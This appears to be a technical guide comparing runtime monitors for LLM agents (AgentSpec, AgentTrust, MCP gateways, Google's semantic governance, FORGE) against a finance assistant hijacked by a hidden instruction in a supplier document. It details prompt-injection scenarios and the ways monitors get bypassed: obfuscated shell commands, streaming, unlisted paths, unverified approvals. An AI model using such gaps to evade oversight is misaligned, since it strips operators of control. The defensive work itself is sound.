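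A check inside the email block protects every connection to it. The block does its work in a method called `run`, so the check has to go there, before the line that sends the message. AutoGPT's *Block SDK Guide* tells developers to raise exceptions and not to catch them in the block, because the platform handles errors at a higher level, so the check can refuse a message by raising an exception.

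To cover every block, the check has to go into the code they all share. *AutoGPT 源码深度剖析与生产应用教程*, a Chinese tutorial on the platform's source code, locates the common `Block` class in `backend/blocks/_base.py`. Changing that class means maintaining a private copy of part of the platform. A company that runs its own server can do this, but a user of the hosted service can't.

One block can also contain an entire agent loop. In January 2026, AutoGPT added a mode to `SmartDecisionMakerBlock` that lets it run tools repeatedly on its own. A checking block placed after it on the canvas might receive only the final output, after the tools have had their side effects. The check then has to go inside the loop or inside the tools. By March, AutoGPT had renamed the block `OrchestratorBlock`, which would break any patch that uses the old name.

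The AutoGPT platform has also added controls that may make some patches unnecessary. One is a block that pauses for human review, with a Safe Mode switch that applies to all such blocks in a graph. Another, added in January 2026, is a review system for blocks that require approval. A company should find out who can turn these controls off before relying on them.

### AgentSpec

AgentSpec, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ICSE software engineering conference in April 2026, combines a patch on the agent loop with a small language for writing rules. Wang and colleagues built it on LangChain 0.3.13, where it intercepts `_iter_next_step` at three points:

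- Before an action runs, a rule can still prevent the side effect.
- After an action has produced a result, a rule can respond to what the tool returned, such as a hidden instruction in a document.
- When the agent finishes, a rule can check the end of the task.

A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to enforce if they hold. For the finance assistant, a rule might be:

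```
rule @inspect_email_after_reading
trigger
    send_email
check
    has_read_supplier_document
    !is_internal_recipient
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The developer writes each condition as a Python function that takes the user's request and the trajectory so far and returns true or false. The exclamation mark means "not". The rule prompts the employee to confirm an email if the assistant has read a supplier's document during the run and the recipient is outside the company.

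A rule applies only when all its conditions are true, and the conditions describe the dangerous case. If the developer forgot the exclamation mark, the rule would hold internal emails and let outside ones through. The language has no "or", so alternatives need separate rules or a single Python function that combines them. A rule with no conditions applies every time its event occurs.

AgentSpec has four enforcement actions:

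- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed, and ends the run if the user refuses.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the developer has defined in advance, such as notifying the accounts department.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it has violated and asks it to plan a corrective action.

None of these skips just one call and continues the run. If the employee refuses the suspicious email under `user_inspection`, the run ends, perhaps before the assistant has written the summary. `llm_self_examine` comes closest, but it leaves the next step to the model that proposed the violation. If a hidden instruction caused the violation, it is still in the conversation, so the developer should make sure the rules also check the corrective action.

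AgentSpec's rules don't mention LangChain, so a company can avoid some of the rewriting that Microsoft criticises in framework-specific controls. But the code that intercepts actions is still specific to one framework. Wang and colleagues suggest intercepting the `handle_function_call` method of the `ToolAgent` class in Microsoft's AutoGen, but someone would have to write that patch, and probably new condition functions for the tools.

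### How AgentSpec performed

For the code test, Wang and colleagues gave 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark to an agent that writes and runs Python. There were 30 instructions in each of 25 categories, including copying sensitive files and creating a reverse shell, which lets an outsider control the computer. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, then inspected the flagged programs themselves.

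The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues claim that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions, but the flagged share is that high only if two categories are excluded. The agent ran 58 programs in those categories, and the rules flagged none. Wang and colleagues inspected these programs and found that the agent hadn't included the requested bugs, so there was nothing to flag. Without them, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

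Most of the remaining gap comes from the side-channel category, where a program can leak information indirectly, for instance through the time it takes to run. The rules flagged only 3 of the 25 programs in that category. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and allowed 58 to proceed because they could do no damage, so about one warning in six was a false alarm. Every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, so the test didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

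Some of the code checks are also easy to evade. One rule requires inspection if a program contacts an address outside an approved list and prints what it receives. The rule checks for these conditions in the program's source text, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing data flow would be more accurate. They also suggest detecting file deletion by looking for a command such as `os.system("rm")`, but a program can delete files with other Python functions, and an agent under an attacker's influence might well use them.

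The second test ran a simulated household robot on the SafeAgentBench benchmark. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed 78.57% of the dangerous tasks in the breakage category and 68.75% in the property damage category. With AgentSpec, it completed none in any of the ten hazard categories, though it had also completed none in the liquid damage category without AgentSpec. Twelve handwritten rules covered 250 risky tasks. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as suitable, such as houseplants, covered 96 of them.

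That rule works well because it lists what is safe and blocks everything else. The finance assistant's list of approved recipients works the same way. But such a list can also block harmless actions nobody thought to include. With the rules in place, the robot's completion rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in thirteen of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. That may be acceptable for a robot that can start a fire, but a company would have to decide whether it is acceptable for an assistant that needs to pay invoices on time.

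In a third test, handwritten rules kept a self-driving car within the law in all eight scenarios. But in all three tests, the rules addressed hazards that the benchmarks had already described. The results show that AgentSpec can enforce a suitable rule, but they don't show that developers will think of that rule before an accident.

The checks took little time. Evaluating the conditions averaged 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, while whole runs averaged 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. Reading a rule into the system took another 1.42 milliseconds. These figures exclude the wait for a person to answer under `user_inspection` or for a model to respond under `llm_self_examine`, which can be far longer.

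### Rules written by a language model

Wang and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI's o1 model could write the rules. They gave it a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and, for the code agent and the robot, a tenth of the risky cases as examples. When tested on the rest, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. The researchers' own rules flagged 79%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 79% counts only programs that the agent tried to run, whereas the o1 figure covers the benchmark cases set aside for testing.

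The robot results are harder to interpret because the paper reports 95.56% for two different measures. It gives 95.56% as the rules' precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, and 70.96% as their recall, the share of risky cases that the rules flag. But it also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases on which the rules acted, which is recall. The rules therefore missed either 4% or 29% of the hazards. A rate of 95.56% would fit 215 of the 225 test cases, which favours the lower miss rate, but the paper's discussion of missed hazards uses 70.96%. A developer would be wise to plan for the 29% miss rate.

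In the rules it wrote for the code agent, o1 sometimes copied its examples too closely. When asked to protect critical configuration files, it listed the files in its examples and missed similar ones. For the robot, it wrote a rule about misplacing lit candles that never checked whether the robot was holding one. Another rule was meant to keep unsuitable objects off a stove but missed a kettle full of wine. Given a vague requirement, o1 banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

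o1 wrote the car's rules without examples, and they prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. In two of the others, the rules failed to specify the right behaviour at traffic lights, and in the third they imposed a speed limit only in the fast lane. One successful but crude rule avoided collisions by making the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

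A finance company could expect similar mistakes. If it asked a model to write a rule that stops the assistant from emailing sensitive documents, the rule might cover the payroll file in the example but not next year's. If it asked for a rule against "suspicious invoices", the model might write one that blocks every payment.

### When the patched function changes

A patch depends on code that the framework's developers never promised to keep. The underscore at the start of `_iter_next_step` marks it as internal by Python convention, although it is documented in the source code as a method developers can override. They can do this in a subclass of `AgentExecutor` instead of replacing the function everywhere. This is tidier, but it protects only the agents that use the subclass.

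LangChain changed the code around this function even before version 1. In an older release, the component that streams an agent's steps called `_take_next_step`. In version 0.3, asynchronous streaming calls `_aiter_next_step` directly. If a developer had added a check by replacing `_take_next_step` and its asynchronous version, the check would have stopped running on those streamed runs without raising an error.

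The move to version 1 caused both obvious and silent failures. In *Versions of langchain libraries do not satisfy*, a post on LangChain's forum, Samir_AI reported that `AgentExecutor` could no longer be imported from `langchain.agents` in version 1.2.10. Code that patches the class at its old location would fail in the same way, which is inconvenient but safe because the program stops before the agent acts.

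The answer on the forum was to import the class from `langchain_classic`. According to Supermodel Tools' *_iter_next_step()*, the function still exists there with the same structure, and Supermodel Tools also documents its asynchronous counterpart. An AgentSpec-style patch could therefore keep working if the developer corrects the import and the agent stays on the old class.

The monitor fails silently when the developer updates the agent but not the monitor. LangChain recommends `create_agent`, which runs on LangGraph and never calls `AgentExecutor`. If `langchain-classic` is still installed, the patch loads without an error but replaces a function that nothing uses. The finance assistant still answers questions, reads documents and sends emails, but no rule checks these actions. Later in the same forum thread, a helper advised Samir_AI to ignore the deprecation warnings and only check that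 the program worked, a test that an agent with no monitor would pass.

In version 1, `create_agent` also rejects a custom tools node, so a developer who put a check there has to move it to `wrap_tool_call`. LangChain also changed the name of the model-calling step in streamed output from "agent" to "model". A monitor that looks for proposed tool calls under the old name would find none, and its operator might conclude that the agent had not proposed any.

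Pinning the framework's version prevents an unexpected update from breaking the patch, but it also blocks security updates, so the developer eventually has to upgrade. Before each release, the developer can replace the model with a stub that always proposes a forbidden but harmless call, then confirm that the monitor blocks it. The test should use the real agent loop in every mode the company runs, whether synchronous, asynchronous or streaming.

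The tools can provide a second safeguard. The monitor can issue a one-time approval for each call it permits, and `send_email` can require that approval before it runs. If an update disconnects the monitor, the assistant stops sending emails, and someone will soon notice.

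## Checks outside the agent's process

Wrappers, patches and most hooks run in the same process as the agent's loop, so they share its memory, files and passwords. If the finance assistant had a tool that ran model-written Python in the same process, that code could remove the check on `send_email`, or skip it by using the mail password the process already holds. A compromised package that the agent imports has the same access. Yang acknowledges that AgentTrust's interceptor runs inside the agent's trust boundary, and treats an attacker who already controls the runtime as out of scope.

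Code in the agent's process can't alter a check that runs under a different user account or on a different machine. This separation largely meets Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor, but not the requirement that the monitor always be invoked. To meet that requirement, the agent must have no way to send the email except through the check. The simplest method is to take away the agent's credentials. If only the external check has the mail password, code in the agent's process can still contact the mail server, but it can't log in.

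Cloud computing has used a similar arrangement for years. Companies that split an application into many small services often place a proxy, called a sidecar, next to each one. Steinder and Franke describe how the sidecar intercepts all of a service's traffic and encrypts, rate-limits and records it, without changes to the service's code. They say an agent platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request," so they want agent platforms to work the same way.

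A safety monitor can intercept an agent's calls the way a sidecar does, but it can't rely on the same kind of rules to decide which calls to allow. A sidecar's rules typically cover which service may call which, and how often. An agent that reads "clean up old records" might call `delete_records` with a wildcard that matches every record, and the request would pass all of these checks.

What an external check can decide depends on where it sits. For the finance assistant's email, four common placements compare as follows:

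| Placement | Recipient and body | The employee's request | Earlier steps | Local file changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy before the model's API | Yes, as the model proposed them | Yes | Yes, if the agent resends them | Only as proposed calls |
| MCP gateway | Yes, if `send_email` is an MCP tool | Usually not | Earlier MCP calls, if it keeps a record | Only through MCP file tools |
| Proxy for outgoing traffic | Only if it can decrypt and parse the traffic | Usually not | Earlier connections | No |
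| Operating-system limits | No | No | No | Yes |

### A proxy before the model's API

A model-API proxy forwards the agent's requests to the model provider and returns the replies. Most model libraries let the developer redirect requests by changing one setting, the base URL, so a proxy suits an agent whose code the developer doesn't want to modify.

In the finance example, the agent's second request contains the employee's question and the supplier's document, including the hidden instruction. The model's reply contains the `send_email` call with the outside address. The proxy can therefore compare the call with what the employee asked for. If the proxy removes the call from the reply, the framework won't run it.

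The proxy can't monitor what the agent does with a call after the proxy lets it through. A wrapper might change the recipient, or `pay_invoice` might email a receipt, and neither action involves the model's API. For `read_file`, the proxy receives the path but not the actual file it points to. It receives the result only when the framework includes it in the next request.

The history can have gaps too. Some frameworks shorten long conversations, and some model APIs store the conversation on the provider's side, so a request may contain only the newest messages. The only dependable way to control tools that run on the provider's servers is to remove them from the request, as with a monitor inside the loop.

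To enforce checks at the proxy, the developer has to change the base URL, move the provider's key from the agent to the proxy, and block direct connections to the provider. If the developer only changes the base URL, code in the agent can still use the key to bypass the proxy.

### An MCP gateway

An MCP gateway sits between the agent and the MCP servers that run its tools. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can work there or through framework hooks. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* argues that a fixed rule should allow, deny or hold each call at the gateway, because a model can interpret its own guardrails inconsistently.

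If `send_email` runs on an MCP server, the gateway receives the tool's name, the recipient and the body, and can refuse an outside address before the server acts. Unlike a model-API proxy, it receives these values after any wrapper in the agent has changed them. But an MCP call normally doesn't include the employee's request, so the gateway can't check whether anyone asked for an email. If `read_file` calls also go through the gateway, it could keep a record of them and apply a stricter rule once the assistant has read a supplier's document.

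The rules a gateway offers may be coarser than this. Agent Gateway, Google's entry and exit point for agents hosted on its cloud, can restrict an agent to named MCP tools. The sample rule in Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* allows two tools, `get_weather` and `get_location`. A rule that checked only the name of an email tool would allow every email or none. To check the recipient, the developer has to connect a separate authorisation service that receives the full body of each request. An allow rule also has to permit the protocol's housekeeping messages, or the agent can't open a session.

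A gateway misses any tool that isn't on an MCP server behind it. The finance assistant's `send_email` began as an ordinary Python function, so someone would have to move it to a server first. Some MCP servers are programs that the agent starts on its own machine and communicates with without using the network, so these need to move behind the gateway as well. The remaining servers should accept connections only from the gateway, and the tools' passwords should be stored on the servers or the gateway, not with the agent.

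### A proxy for outgoing traffic

A proxy for outgoing traffic covers connections from any code the agent runs, including a Python script or a `curl` command that bypasses every tool. The proxy can at least check each connection's destination. If the hidden instruction led the assistant to upload data to an unknown server, a list of approved destinations would stop the upload.

The email is harder to judge. If `send_email` uses the company's own mail server, the proxy detects only a connection to an approved destination. The recipient's address is encrypted, so the proxy can't distinguish a message to a colleague from one to a thief. Yang makes the same point about sandboxes, noting that an agent can send out a customer database over a permitted connection without leaving its sandbox.

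Decrypting the traffic helps if the proxy can parse it. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* explains that the gateway carries all HTTP traffic but extracts details such as tool names only from MCP requests. To inspect an email sent through a provider's ordinary web interface, a company would need a service that can parse that interface's traffic. Mail servers often use a different protocol, SMTP, which an HTTP proxy may not handle.

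This placement can require more reconfiguration than the others. To decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate, which the agent's software must trust. According to Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway*, Google adds the certificate automatically when it builds the agent from source code. A company that supplies its own container image has to install the certificate and set several variables so that Python's web libraries use it.

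The gateway also blocks every destination that no policy permits. It matches hostnames exactly and accepts no wildcards, so the developer has to list each regional and secure variant of an address that the agent's libraries might use. Omitting the model's own address can stop the agent from deploying. According to a forum answer in *Outbound networking / static IP for Vertex AI Agent Engine (Gemini Enterprise)*, a hosted agent loses its default internet access when its traffic goes through the company's private network, and the company has to build another route to the internet.

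The network has to drop any agent traffic that bypasses the proxy. Setting a proxy address in the agent's environment is not enough, because programs can ignore the setting.

### Operating-system limits

The operating system can supply that restriction. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can block whole types of system call, such as those that start another program. A network namespace gives a process its own set of network connections. A container combines namespaces with a separate view of the file system.

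If the finance assistant runs in a network namespace whose only connection leads to the proxy, its Python code and any `curl` command it starts can't reach the mail server directly. The kernel enforces this on every program in the container.

At this level, the email is a series of bytes written to a connection. A seccomp filter can examine the type of system call and its numeric arguments, but not the text in memory that those arguments point to, so it can't distinguish recipients and can only permit or forbid the connection. It also has no access to the employee's request or the agent's earlier steps.

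These limits are most useful for files, because checks placed elsewhere miss changes that the agent's own code makes on disk. The developer can give the assistant read-only access to the invoice folder and leave the payroll folder out of the container. Attempts to change an invoice or open a payroll file then fail, even if the path in the tool's arguments is misleading. Steinder and Franke also propose keeping agent-written code in a shadow copy of the file system until someone has reviewed it.

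The framework's code can stay as it is, but someone has to find out which files, programs and connections the agent needs. The container also has to run without administrative rights or access to the software that controls containers, since either might let the agent change its own limits. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape the container.

These limits work best with a gateway. The operating system can force every connection through the gateway without interpreting any of them, and the gateway can then check the recipient. Khan requires every path to a side effect to pass through the gate, which is hard to achieve any other way once an agent can run arbitrary code.

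### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, use a language model as a judge at the model API. They work with any framework, as long as the agent sends its traffic through Agent Gateway.

According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the gateway intercepts each model response that proposes a tool call. It uses the agent's identity to look up the company's rules, then sends these to a policy engine with the proposed call and the chat history. The engine also receives the user's current prompt and the descriptions of the available tools. It makes two checks, and a call has to pass both:

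- **User intent:** does the call match what the user asked for? This check is on by default and needs no rules.
- **Constraints:** does the call comply with the company's rules? Administrators write these in plain English, for one tool or for all of an agent's tools, and the engine doesn't translate them into a policy language.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reports an example from Google much like the finance assistant. An agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that quarterly results can go only to example.com addresses before the earnings release. An email to the company's controller passes. The engine denies an email to an outside investor, copied to a personal Gmail address, because it breaks the rule. Finally, a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete a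 folder's drafts. The intent check denies the deletion because the user hadn't asked for it.

The same check should stop the finance assistant from emailing internal data when the employee wanted only a summary. A vague request gives the check less information. Google's overview gives the example of a user telling an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can." Forwarding an email might well count as processing it, so a company that allows such requests also needs explicit constraints.

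#### What happens on a denial

When the engine denies a call, it replaces the call with a denial message in the format of the model provider's API. The framework receives what looks like an ordinary reply without that tool call, so the email is never sent. By default, the message includes the judge's reason. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes how administrators can show users a fixed message instead, which avoids revealing how a rule works.

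It is less clear what happens when a reply proposes both a permitted call and a forbidden one. Google's overview describes removing the proposed call, while Help Net Security describes the engine replacing the whole response. The logs contain a verdict for each tool and an overall verdict. A developer whose agent often makes several calls at once should test whether the permitted ones still run.

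#### Dry-run mode

In dry-run mode, the engine evaluates every call and logs its verdict and reason but blocks nothing. A company can run its existing agent this way for a few weeks, find the harmless calls that the judge would have denied, and reword the rules. Google recommends this because the judge's verdicts can vary.

Dry-run mode and the intent check are set in the same metadata field of the gateway's configuration, but each of Google's sample commands sets only one of them. Sending only the setting that switches off the intent check during a trial could therefore end dry-run mode and start enforcement early. A developer who wants both settings should send them together, then check the result.

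#### Where the check does not apply

The engine does not evaluate streamed responses, which chat applications commonly use to show text as the model generates it. Google's troubleshooting table lists "no verdict or an error" as the result of a streamed call, and Google advises developers to turn streaming off. If someone later turned it back on to make the finance assistant more responsive, emails might go out unchecked.

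Requests can also miss the engine because the gateway forwards a request for evaluation only if its path matches one the developer has listed, such as `/v1/messages` for Anthropic's API. If the developer switches to a provider with a different path, requests to it aren't evaluated until someone adds that path. Google's sample configuration sets `failOpen` to false, which makes the gateway refuse traffic when it can't reach the engine, but this doesn't help with requests whose paths aren't listed.

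The judge also has no independent source of facts. Google advises companies to give the agent's system instructions any information that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release. A rule in Google Cloud's *Best practices* forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's approval. The engine allows a campaign after the user writes that a named vice president has approved the budget, because it finds the approval in the conversation. An employee could make the same claim about an invoice without having asked anyone, so payments need a check against an approval record.

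The judge also relies on tool descriptions to interpret a call. The engine cuts each action's description after 750 characters and each parameter's description after 300, so the judge may never receive a warning about outside recipients if it comes at the end of a long description.

#### What an existing agent needs

The agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime, with its own identity and a gateway setting. According to Google's setup guide, neither can be changed on a deployed agent, so an agent without them has to be redeployed. But Google's routing guide gives a command for attaching a gateway to an existing agent if it was created on or after 29 April 2026. Because the guides differ, developers should plan for redeployment. They can keep the agent's LangGraph code, for example, but moving a finance assistant from the company's own server to Google's cloud is a larger project than adding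 middleware.

### The gateway as a target

Moving credentials from agents to a gateway makes the gateway a more valuable target for attackers than any single agent, because it holds the keys for the model, the mail system and the payment provider. The gateway is also a single point of failure, since every agent behind it stops working if it goes down.

A recent incident shows that the first concern is realistic. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a common interface to many model providers, and companies also run it as a gateway. On 24 March 2026, two releases on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, contained code that stole credentials. According to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, the package has over 95 million downloads a month, and the code sent secrets including cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords to the attacker's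 server. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned that the code also installed a backdoor.

FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the bad releases were withdrawn the same day. Willison (2026) estimates that they were available for only a few hours. The attack seems to have started with an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process.

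The incident is weaker evidence against separate gateways than it may appear, because the malicious code could run wherever someone had installed a bad release, including inside an agent's own process. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that quotes LiteLLM's statement, says that customers who ran the official gateway image were not affected. That image used fixed versions of its dependencies and didn't rely on the compromised packages. In this case, the isolated gateway was safer than a library that updated automatically to the newest release.

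Fixed versions are therefore one reply to the objection. Another is to apply the same outgoing-traffic limits to the gateway as to the agents. The gateway needs to reach only a short list of model providers and tool servers, so blocking all other destinations could have stopped stolen keys from reaching the attacker's server. Short-lived credentials also help, because a stolen one soon expires. If a key does leak, replacing it in one gateway is quicker than finding every agent that has a copy.

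A gateway can fail to enforce its policy correctly even when it has not been compromised. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes flaws, since fixed, in which an open-source gateway's policy did not always apply to the request it forwarded. A company that relies on a gateway has to install security updates promptly, and if it pins the gateway to a specific version, it has to make those updates deliberately.

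Running several copies of the gateway reduces the risk of an outage but doesn't remove it. The gateway should refuse `send_email` and `pay_invoice` calls when its policy service is down, since a late payment is usually easier to repair than a fraudulent one. A company might let `read_file` continue if the files aren't sensitive. It can also keep the payment key in a separate service with its own limit on amounts, so that someone who takes over the gateway can't empty the account.

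## Rules that decide whether a call may run

Every monitor needs a policy, the rules by which it decides whether a call may run. The simplest rules apply to one call at a time. For example, the check on `send_email` only compares the recipient with the company's own addresses.

### Rules on a single call

A monitor can use an allowlist, and allow only the actions on it, or a blocklist, and allow every action except those on it. Allowlists are usually safer. For example, a company can list its suppliers' bank accounts, but not every account a thief might open.

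A monitor can also limit the arguments of a permitted tool, for example by refusing any `pay_invoice` call above $5,000. It has to check each value as the tool will interpret it. If the tool has a currency field, an amount of 5,000 could be in dollars or in pounds. The path `invoices/../payroll/june.xlsx` starts with a permitted folder but leads to the payroll folder, so the monitor must work out the real location before comparing it with the list of permitted folders. A limit on each payment also doesn't cap the total, so an agent could still make ten payments of $4,900.

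Shell commands are harder to check because the same command can be written in many ways. `rm -rf /` tries to delete every file on the computer, and so does `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which doesn't contain the text "rm -rf". Yang's AgentTrust rewrites commands in plainer forms by replacing variables with their values, decoding escaped characters and joining fragments split by quotation marks. It then checks the original and every rewritten version against 170 rules and keeps the most severe verdict, so rewriting can never make a command look safer.

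AgentTrust doesn't execute any part of a command to interpret it, since that could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. It therefore can't recognise a command name that the shell determines only at run time. By default, it allows any action that matches no rule or risk pattern, though developers can set it to hold these actions for review.

### How AgentTrust performed

Yang tested AgentTrust on two sets of labelled actions. In the first set, of 300 actions, it let through 7 of the 129 it should have blocked, and it flagged 3 of the 133 harmless ones. In the second set, of 630 actions, it let through 22 of the 344 it should have blocked, and it flagged 4 of the 188 harmless ones. When Yang switched off the rewriting of shell commands, missed attacks in the second set rose from 22 to 54, which is good evidence that the rewriting helps. A simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed more than 85%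 of the attacks in both sets.

The results are much weaker evidence of how AgentTrust would handle new attacks. Yang developed the rules using the first set and labeled it alone. The second set came later, but whenever it exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The reported accuracy on the second set is 96.7% in one table and 95.4% in two others. The higher figure allows for only 21 mistakes, fewer than the 22 missed attacks, so the two counts can't come from the same run.

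AgentTrust also has a component that looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a sensitive file, encoding it and sending it out. Switching it off changed none of the accuracy figures, because the tests presented each action on its own and cleared the history in between. The tests therefore don't show whether the component works.

### Why one call is not enough

Suppose an employee asks the finance assistant to summarise a supplier's public price list and email the summary to the supplier. This email is harmless. But if the assistant has read a document with a hidden instruction and then opened the payroll file, an email to the same address might contain everyone's salary. Both calls use the same tool and have the same recipient, and the assistant could paraphrase the salaries so that no text filter recognises them.

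Policy engines such as OPA and Cedar are stateless, like Microsoft's. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that this is the wrong design for agents, because a series of permitted actions can together cause a leak. Tallam, who works for an AI vendor, also objects to including the session's history in each request. That seems too strict for simple cases, since a single true-or-false value for "has read a supplier's document" is easy to pass along. Passing the history becomes impractical when a rule depends on which document influenced which message, especially if several agents are working at once.

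### What a monitor can enforce in principle

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) precisely describes the rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop a program. They are all safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, a rule is enforceable in this way only if each run can be judged from its own sequence of actions and a run that complies never passes through a violation. "Never email an outside address after opening the payroll file" meets both conditions. The monitor can record that the file was opened and stop the run when it tries to send the email.

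No monitor can enforce the rule "Pay every approved invoice eventually" by stopping a run. However long an invoice has been waiting, the assistant might still pay it, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the assistant would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid. With a Friday deadline, the monitor could detect a missed payment, but it couldn't prevent one by stopping the assistant.

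Later researchers studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions or insert their own. These can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, if every payment must be followed by a ledger entry, the monitor can write the entry itself. Middleware that refuses one call and lets the run continue can already suppress actions, and AgentSpec's `invoke_action` can insert them. In theory, a monitor could also pay overdue invoices, but it would need the payment password and would be doing the assistant's job.

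A monitor that observes only one run also cannot enforce strict secrecy. An email reveals nothing about the payroll file only if the assistant would have written the same email had the file been different, and a single run cannot show that. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that refuses any outside email the payroll file could have influenced. This rule also blocks some harmless emails, but the monitor can apply it using the record of what the assistant has read.

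### FORGE

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which enforces rules of this kind in existing agents. FORGE wraps the functions that dispatch tool calls in Langroid, Google's ADK and LangChain, and leaves the agent loop unchanged. It also wraps the request methods of `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for web traffic, in case a tool contacts a website directly. To support another framework, a developer has to find its dispatch function and attach the same wrapper.

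Each wrapper records what happened and, before an action with a side effect, waits for a decision from a separate policy engine. FORGE stores the record as an event graph of messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. A model's reply depends on every message the model received, and a tool's result depends on the call that produced it.

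The graph is more accurate than a chronological list. If two agents work at the same time, one may read a stranger's document just before the other sends an email. A list would make the document look relevant to the email, whereas the graph connects them only if information could have passed between the agents.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. For the finance assistant, they might look like this:

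```
untrusted(E) :- supplier_document(E).
untrusted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), untrusted(F).

secret(E) :- payroll_file(E).
secret(E) :- depends_on(E, F), secret(F).

deny(A) :- outside_email(A), untrusted(A), secret(A).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is untrusted if it is a supplier's document, or if it depends on another untrusted event. The rules for secrets work the same way. The last rule denies an email to an outside address if it is both untrusted and secret. Here is how the engine applies them:

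| Event | What happens | Untrusted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee asks for a summary | No | No |
| 2 | The model calls `read_file` on the supplier's document | No | No |
| 3 | The document arrives, with its hidden instruction | Yes, as a supplier's document | No |
| 4 | The model calls `read_file` on the payroll file | Yes, through event 3 | No |
| 5 | The payroll data arrives | Yes, through event 4 | Yes, as the payroll file |
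| 6 | The model calls `send_email` with an outside address | Yes, through event 5 | Yes, through event 5 |

The engine derives `deny` for event 6, and FORGE blocks the email. If the assistant had never opened the payroll file, the email would be untrusted but not secret, and this rule would allow it. The rule would also allow the assistant to send payroll data outside if the assistant had read nothing untrusted. A company that wants to forbid this needs another rule.

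The rules for `untrusted` and `secret` are recursive, so the engine can follow a chain of influence of any length. Evaluation in plain Datalog always finishes with a single answer, and its running time grows manageably with the number of events. FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, including language models, but a rule that calls a model is only as reliable as the model's answer.

A policy can contain rules that allow actions and rules that deny them. FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another allows it, so someone who adds a permission for the company's auditors can't accidentally cancel the ban on leaking payroll data. If at least one rule allows the action and none denies it, the action goes ahead. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default set by the company, and for `pay_invoice` the safer default is to refuse.

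### What FORGE has to observe

The example policy never blocks `read_file`, but its verdict on the email depends on two earlier `read_file` results. A monitor attached only to `send_email` would have no record of either. FORGE therefore has to observe file reads, messages between agents and approvals, as well as the actions it might stop.

Palumbo and colleagues give another example, a coding agent that may not push code to a shared repository until security scans have checked every recent edit. FORGE has to record each edit and scan to decide whether to allow the push. The graph also shows whether the scan came after the edit, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and changing the code later.

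Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a gap in the record can let a harmful call through or block a legitimate one, depending on the rule. If FORGE failed to record the payroll file, the engine would treat the email as not secret and let it through. But if a rule denied every payment without an approval and FORGE failed to record the approval, the engine would block a legitimate payment. When a missing event could let a harmful call through, a rule that requires proof of permission is safer than one that checks for signs of danger.

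FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action passes through its wrappers, and on an accurate record of events and the connections between them. Code that opens a raw network connection, for example, bypasses the wrappers. If a wrapped function starts several tasks at once, the engine may reach a verdict before it has received all the relevant events. Like other in-process checks, FORGE needs operating-system limits around an agent that can run arbitrary code. Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the policy as written, which may differ from what its writer meant.

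### Security and completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while some tool results contain malicious instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran each setup five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, the agent also had a simple defence that comes with the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

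| Defence added to the repeated request | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

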